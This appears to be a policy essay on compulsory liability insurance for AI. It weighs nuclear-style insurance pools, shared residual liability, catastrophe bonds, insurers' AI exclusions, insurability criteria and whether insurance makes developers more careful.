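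Besides the judgment-proof problem, Trout gave a reason to make insurance compulsory even for rich developers. The companies that race furthest ahead may be those that most underestimate the danger, and a premium makes them pay each year based on an insurer's estimate of the risk rather than their own. He also expected insurers modeled on those in the nuclear industry to inspect developers and fund safety research, though how well insurers do such work is disputed.

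Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has also called for AI developers to carry the kind of insurance that nuclear operators carry.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued for compulsory insurance in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026). He was responding to proposals for the government to license private auditors, whom developers would choose and pay. He compared these auditors to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had a reason to be lenient because the issuers of securities could take their business elsewhere. An insurer, by contrast, would lose its own money if it was too lenient.

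The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent, so it would not need to judge which models were safe. Policies would run for a year and cover the developer as a whole. The insurer would reassess the risk if the developer undertook a large new training run or decided to let anyone download a model. Developers whose models were hard to evaluate would pay more, which would give them a reason to be open about their systems.

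This argument is strong for losses that an insurer could pay. As Weil acknowledged, it fails for the largest disasters, because they would bankrupt the insurer too. The insurer therefore has little reason to price them properly. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight of extreme risks. He also wants courts to award punitive damages after near misses, when the developer still exists and can pay.

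### Who would pay for a catastrophe

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026), a group of insurers, researchers and AI company employees proposed a "coverage tower" for these larger losses. Private insurers would take the first losses. An industry mutual, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders, and bonds sold to investors might cover the next layer, and the government would cover the rest. The group thought private markets could survive losses in the low tens of billions of dollars, but called the tower's proportions illustrative.

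The group has a commercial interest in the proposal. Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells audits of AI agents and arranges liability cover for them. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that its early investors include Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, and AIUC's Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that he expected a $500 billion market. The listed authors also include Weil and staff of the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, Anthropic and OpenAI, although being listed did not mean endorsing every claim. Few of these organisations would lose business if companies had to buy more insurance, though that does not make the proposal wrong.

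Under the Price-Anderson Act, Congress has promised only to consider what to do about damage beyond the first two layers of coverage, so the group was wrong to describe a third layer paid for by the government. If an AI compensation scheme copied the Act exactly, compensation for victims of the worst disasters would depend on a vote in Congress.

If a developer cannot pay for all the harm it causes, other developers could be charged for the shortfall before taxpayers are. Ben Gil Friedman, then a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed a version of this in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025). Suppose a developer causes $80 billion in harm and can pay only $50 billion. Its four rivals would owe the remaining $30 billion, divided according to how risky each was. A rival judged twice as risky as each of the other three would owe $12 billion, and the other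 three would owe $6 billion each.

Friedman would normally make the responsible company spend everything it had before other companies paid, so that it could not gamble with their money. He hoped that rivals would then share safety tools and agree on common precautions. His suggested measures of risk, which include computing power, model size and revenue from AI, are less convincing because they measure how big a company is. A developer that greatly improved its security would still owe as much unless the formula also counted its precautions.

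Catastrophe bonds would draw on investors' money instead. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that investors put money into a separate legal entity and that the developer pay them a high rate of return, which would vary with an independent safety rating. If a defined disaster occurs, the money goes towards the losses and the investors don't get it back. The trigger might be a court judgment, which is accurate but slow, or a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to computers above some threshold. A measurable trigger would be faster, but a disaster might happen without meeting it.

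The article guessed that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand 10% to 14% a year in return. Five developers each paying $10 million a year could then support $350 million to $500 million of cover. That is about the size of the first layer of cover for a nuclear site, but the annual price would be more than thirty times as high. The article suggested that the market might grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years, which would still be a small part of a tower meant for catastrophes.

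### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Critics of comparing AI to nuclear technology point out that nuclear weapons have centralised control and clear physical limits, which AI systems lack. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that civilian nuclear power stations are the better model, because they too could cause more harm than ordinary compensation could cover. The comparison is fair in that respect, but the nuclear insurance scheme depends on features of power stations that AI doesn't share.

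A reactor accident happens in one place and instruments can detect the radiation, so every other American insurance policy can fairly easily exclude nuclear accidents and leave them to Price-Anderson. This line would be harder to draw for AI. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over what counts as an insurable "AI incident". If criminals use a model to help plan an attack on a power grid, lawyers could argue for years about whether the special scheme or an ordinary policy should pay.

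The industry pool would also have far fewer members. Five AI developers would have to pay $3 billion each to match the $15 billion that Price-Anderson can raise from 95 reactors. The richest could afford it, but a disaster bad enough to need the money might drive away their customers and investors. Reactor owners face some of this risk too, although people still need electricity after an accident.

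The most serious difference from nuclear power is that AI losses may be correlated. A meltdown at one plant does not cause meltdowns at the other 94. But according to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so a single defect could cause losses at thousands of firms on the same day. They therefore advised insurers of businesses that use AI to exclude, for now, losses caused by the failure of a supplier's model.

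Suppose the shop with the delivery robot bought such a policy, and a faulty update made robots all over the country speed onto the pavement. The shop's insurer could refuse to pay the pedestrian. She would then need to claim against the model's developer, which would need enough cover to pay her and everyone else the robots had hit. This is probably the best reason to require insurance from developers as well as operators, even though the risk of so many claims at once also makes developers' insurance harder to provide.

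### What American lawmakers have proposed

The main American measures that Weil discusses would have private bodies check developers, but none would require developers to carry insurance. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors, who would report to federal overseers. Weil supports an insurance requirement, but lawmakers would have to amend the bill to add one.

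California's SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private body. The bill failed in the 2026 session. Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme in which up to five approved bodies can certify companies. A certificate helps a company in court but does not fully protect it. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for correlated losses that private insurers cannot absorb. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, its paper on the subject, recommends a layered scheme like Price-Anderson, alongside licensed auditors.

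Adding an insurance requirement to the FRONTIER Act would not by itself make developers strictly liable, so in most cases victims would still have to prove carelessness or a defect. Friedman makes the same point about shared liability, which companies have little reason to fear if courts rarely find any of them liable.

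## The case against a mandate, and the evidence on pricing and safety

Insurance Europe, the European insurers' federation, objected on the day in February 2017 that the European Parliament asked for a robot insurance scheme. In a statement carried in EUbusiness' *Concerns raised over European Parliament robotics report* (2017), the federation argued that compulsory insurance works only with enough claims data, highly standardised risks and plenty of capacity to pay claims, and that robotics had none of these. If producers had to insure anyway, insurers would charge extra for the uncertainty, and the high premiums might keep new products off the market.

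Visser (2022), writing for the federation in *Same again*, made the same case about AI. He added that compulsory cover needs several insurers that want to sell it, and reinsurers, who insure the insurers, that can absorb the largest losses. He thought AI had too many different uses for one duty to insure to fit them all. For example, an insurer can learn little from claims against delivery robots about what to charge for a hiring tool.

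This is a good argument against a blanket duty, but a weaker one against a duty for a single use, such as driverless cars. The complaint about data is also partly circular, because insurers collect claims data by selling policies. Visser also thought a mandate unnecessary because general liability policies usually covered every risk they did not expressly exclude, including risks from new technology. That was reasonable in 2022, but insurers have since started adding such exclusions.

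### A narrower test for compulsory cover

Faure and Li (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, would require insurance only where an activity might cause serious damage and the liable party might be unable to pay. This turns Shavell's judgment-proof problem into a legal test. They criticised the European Parliament's 2020 text for basing the requirement on whether a system was "high-risk" instead. The EU's proposed AI Act classed recruitment software as high-risk because it can harm people's dignity, but a faulty recruitment tool is unlikely to bankrupt the company using it.

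Their other example is a restaurant robot that drops a tray of plates. The owner can pay to replace a guest's ruined dress, but if the accident burns several guests, the damages might be more than the restaurant is worth.

Under this test, the shop with the delivery robot would probably have to insure, but a supermarket chain with the same robot might not, since the damages if the robot knocked someone into traffic could exceed what a small shop owns. Regulators would have to assess each operator's finances as well as its technology, so the test would be harder to enforce than a rule that every robot must be insured.

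Faure and Li also warned that if insurance were the only accepted proof that a company can pay damages, insurers would in effect license AI, because nobody could lawfully use it for a purpose that no insurer would cover. They would accept other proof, such as a bank guarantee, the company's own reserves, or membership of a pool like those in which shipowners cover each other's liabilities. A very rich company can do without insurance, as BP did when it paid enormous damages for the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster from its own resources, but that example doesn't show that less wealthy companies could do the same.

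Whatever form the cover took, they would require one party that controls the activity to hold it, as the law does with cars. Requiring everyone who might be liable to insure separately would add costs without giving the victim much more protection.

### What insurers will cover

The worry about insurers as licensors looks less hypothetical than it did in 2022. More than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS. The news site The Information reported in April that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests. Approval only allows an insurer to use an exclusion, but by November *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini,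 2026) quotes John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warning that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

Many businesses still have "silent" cover, meaning their policies neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* puts more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure in this category, though it attributes the figure only to "a recent report". *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked 55 kinds of AI threat against 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. It found that insurers expressly cover some losses, silently cover others and are excluding the rest.

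AI developers cannot buy nearly enough insurance to cover the disasters that worry supporters of a mandate. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, according to CSIS, while Anthropic agreed to pay five times that amount from its own funds to settle one dispute. Specialist AI policies stop at $25 million to $50 million per customer, which would pay for many individual injuries.

Some of these policies would not help a victim. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) explains that the company's experts examine an AI system and base the price on its error rate, and that the version covering a customer's own losses pays when the AI fails, without anyone having to bring a legal claim. A lender with such a policy could recover money it lost because its screening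 tool failed, but an applicant whom the tool wrongly rejected would get nothing from it.

A policy like this shows that an insurer can test an AI system before setting a price, but it would not satisfy a duty to insure against harm to others. The policy from Armilla, a specialist backed by two Lloyd's of London syndicates, comes closer to what a mandate would require. It covers legal costs and damages when a model performs worse than it should.

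Any mandate would therefore have to specify what a policy must cover. Otherwise the shop could comply by buying a liability policy that excludes AI. Britain's rules for self-driving cars deal with this by restricting the exclusions that an insurer can use against a victim. But an insurer that cannot exclude a risk may refuse to sell the policy, and then the shop could not run its robot.

### Whether insurers can price the risk

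Jia and colleagues wrote their report for the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies. They judged generative AI by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner set out in 1982 for deciding whether a risk is insurable.

| Criterion | Difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|
| Losses occur at random | Hard to establish without good ways to validate systems |
| Largest possible loss | One fault could disrupt many services |
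| Average loss | Fines and damage to reputation can be expensive |
| Frequency of losses | Little data so far, but losses should become frequent enough in the medium term |
| Insurer and customer know the same things | Insurers struggle to check systems and how customers manage them |
| Adequate premiums | Uncertainty raises prices, perhaps beyond what small firms can afford |
| Acceptable limits | Insurers hesitate to promise large sums |
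| Consistency with public policy | Cover for harmful or biased content may be unacceptable |
| Legality | Copyright, liability and AI laws are still changing |

The Geneva Association's summary lists the most serious problems as the largest possible loss, the average loss and the gap in information. CSIS misreads this and lists the frequency of losses instead of their average size.

Jia and colleagues admit that such assessments are subjective. They also consider older kinds of AI, built for narrow tasks, relatively insurable. A robot that only delivers parcels may be more like those systems than like a general-purpose chatbot, so the results do not rule out compulsory insurance for it.

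The report also includes a survey of 600 people who make or influence their companies' insurance decisions, 100 in each of the six largest insurance markets. More than 90% wanted cover for generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums to get it. The authors found this surprisingly high and advised caution. People often say in surveys that they will spend more than they actually do.

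The strong demand in the survey doesn't show that a mandate is unnecessary, because the survey included only businesses that had bought or renewed insurance in the previous three years. It left out the uninsured companies that a mandate is mainly for. Over 70% of medium-sized and large firms would pay the extra 10%, against fewer than 40% of the smallest. The authors suggest that small firms are more sensitive to cost and see less risk. The gap also roughly fits Shavell's theory that a firm with little to lose has little reason to insure.

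Firms that had suffered severe AI failures were especially keen to get insurance. This suggests adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers buy the most insurance, premiums rise to cover their claims, and safer customers drop out. A mandate would help by keeping safer firms in the pool, but they would subsidise the riskier ones unless insurers could tell them apart.

Abraham (who also designed the carmakers' fund with Rabin) and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect worries about whether AI liability can be insured to prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that policies that don't mention AI already cover AI liability, and predict that cover explicitly naming AI will grow as cyber insurance did, from a small start to a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They would also analyse each kind of liability separately, so that trouble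 insuring one kind need not delay cover for bodily injury.

The last suggestion is sensible and would help the pedestrian. The rest is less reassuring, because insurers have been asking permission to remove silent cover. CSIS also estimates that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, which is a long time to wait when AI changes every few months.

Insurers have priced unfamiliar risks before. In the 1970s, with very little data on nuclear accidents, they estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. According to Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, this was roughly right, whereas a government report had estimated once in 20,000 years. Trout argues that AI should be easier to learn about, because testers can cheaply try to make a live AI system fail, which nobody can do with a reactor.

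*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) concludes that insurers price a risk fairly well once they have thought of it, even if they are unsure how large it is, but do badly with risks that have not occurred to them. It reports that life insurers, who had planned for pandemics, coped fairly well with COVID-19, while business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it.

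Trout also cited cyber insurance as a success. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers' claims that year came to only 32.4% of their premiums. Insurers usually aim for 40% to 60%, and Trout treats anything below 40% as a sign of overpricing. The premiums were therefore enough to cover claims, but may have been too high. He also acknowledges that insurers excluded or limited many of the worst losses.

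The insurers Trout spoke to suggested a premium of 6% to 10% of the sum insured for AI catastrophe cover of up to a few hundred million dollars. Typical cyber premiums are 0.05% to 0.5%. A $300 million catastrophe policy would therefore cost $18 million to $30 million, which a leading developer could afford but a start-up probably could not. Trout expected that insurers would not sell cover much above $500 million without government intervention.

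Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability for AI companies could raise the cost of insuring against injury so much that it hurts the people it is meant to protect. This is a serious concern for people who buy AI products, because companies can pass the cost of the extra protection on to them in the price. It matters less for pedestrians, who bear the risk of being injured by a robot without buying anything.

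### Whether insurance makes companies more careful

An insurer can collect enough in premiums to pay claims without knowing which customers are careful. This works for compensating victims, but, as Shavell's theory implies, it will not make a company more careful unless the insurer also rewards or requires precautions.

In *Insuring AI* (2021), the legal scholar Anat Lior made an early case for giving insurers a role in regulating AI. She also argued that insurance can encourage innovation and competition, because small companies struggle to spread their risks on their own. Insurers can influence a customer's behaviour by charging less for safer practices, inspecting the business, making it pay the first part of any loss, or refusing cover until it fixes a problem.

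Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff looked at cyber insurance and concluded in 2025 that liability insurers were unlikely to price AI cover in ways that made companies safer. Cyber premiums depended heavily on things an insurer could easily verify, such as a customer's size and industry, which reveal little about how good its security is.

Worse, insurers sometimes had a reason to make their customers less safe. After a breach, the lawyers they supplied might stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company that had hired them, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. This reduced the company's liability but made it harder to prevent the next breach. An AI developer's insurer could do the same after an accident. Trout accepts this criticism and thinks that solving the problem would require changes in the law, such as mandatory disclosure of incidents and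 liability that does not depend on negligence.

He is more hopeful about monitoring. Cyber insurers have recently begun to scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire, and they now generally require measures such as multi-factor authentication. An insurer can require such a measure without calculating exactly how much risk it removes. But with AI, it is hard to know which measures will still work on next year's models.

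Trout's 2025 study tries to explain why insurance improves safety in some industries and not in others. Trout first asks how careful companies would be without insurance. If they already take proper care, insurance can only make them less careful. If they take too little, perhaps because they could not pay for a disaster or are racing their competitors, a good insurer might improve safety. Trout then asks whether the insurer has the means and the motive to do so. Insurers put more effort into a few large customers than into thousands of small ones, and they do better when they specialise in one industry or when their policyholders own them.

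Evidence from pollution insurance broadly fits this. Cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies more careless, while cover for rare, serious accidents, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, seems to have made them safer.

The economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied how car insurance and liability laws affect road deaths in the United States. Their 2004 paper found strong evidence of moral hazard as more drivers took out insurance, according to Trout. If so, making insurance compulsory could increase road deaths even as it gets more victims paid. The evidence on no-fault schemes is less worrying, as a 2010 review by the research organisation RAND found no conclusive sign that American states with no-fault car insurance had more accidents than other states.

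It is hard to know how far this applies to AI. Moral hazard could be worse among companies, because even an insured driver risks injury or death by taking less care, whereas a company risks only money. On the other hand, an insurer can afford to send engineers to a large AI developer, but it rarely monitors an ordinary driver. In a study of driver monitoring that Trout cites, safer drivers were more likely to accept monitoring in return for a possible discount, and they then became 30% safer still.

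Trout opposes a broad mandate on AI developers and the businesses that use their models, with perhaps $100 million of cover each. He thinks insurers would compete for customers, do little to assess each customer's risk, and base their prices on claims as they came in. He would instead require only the few most advanced developers to insure against named catastrophes, for $2 billion or more. With that much at stake, an insurer would have to assess the risk before any claims came in. Since no ordinary insurer would sell such a policy, the developers would have to form a mutual insurer, or the government would have to make insurers offer cover jointly.

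This may be the best design for preventing catastrophes, but most of the evidence for it is indirect. Safety at nuclear power stations has improved greatly while insurers have inspected them, but a strict public regulator inspects them too. Trout's mandate would also do nothing for the pedestrian, whereas the broad mandate he rejects would at least get her paid if someone was liable for her injury.

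Trout also disagrees with Faure and Li about whether rich companies should be able to insure themselves. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through a captive, an insurer that the developer owns and that covers only the developer, because a captive is too dependent on its owner to challenge it. Faure and Li would accept a captive if it actually had the money to pay claims. They are right if the aim is to pay victims, but Trout is right if the aim is to have an outsider check the developer's safety work, provided the outsider can understand that work. If it cannot, Shavell's argument for a minimum asset requirement applies.

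Trout rated compensation funds lowest. He expected no improvement in safety from a fund like the American one for oil spills, which is financed mainly by a fixed tax on each barrel, and thought such a fund reasonable only alongside strict regulation. Insurance Europe made a similar complaint in 2017, according to EUbusiness, saying that producers might lower their safety standards if taxpayers or the whole industry paid for their accidents. Abraham and Rabin's plan for carmakers would largely avoid this problem once contributions depended on how many people each company's cars had injured. A fund for AI could set contributions this way only for harms that people can count and trace to a particular company's system.
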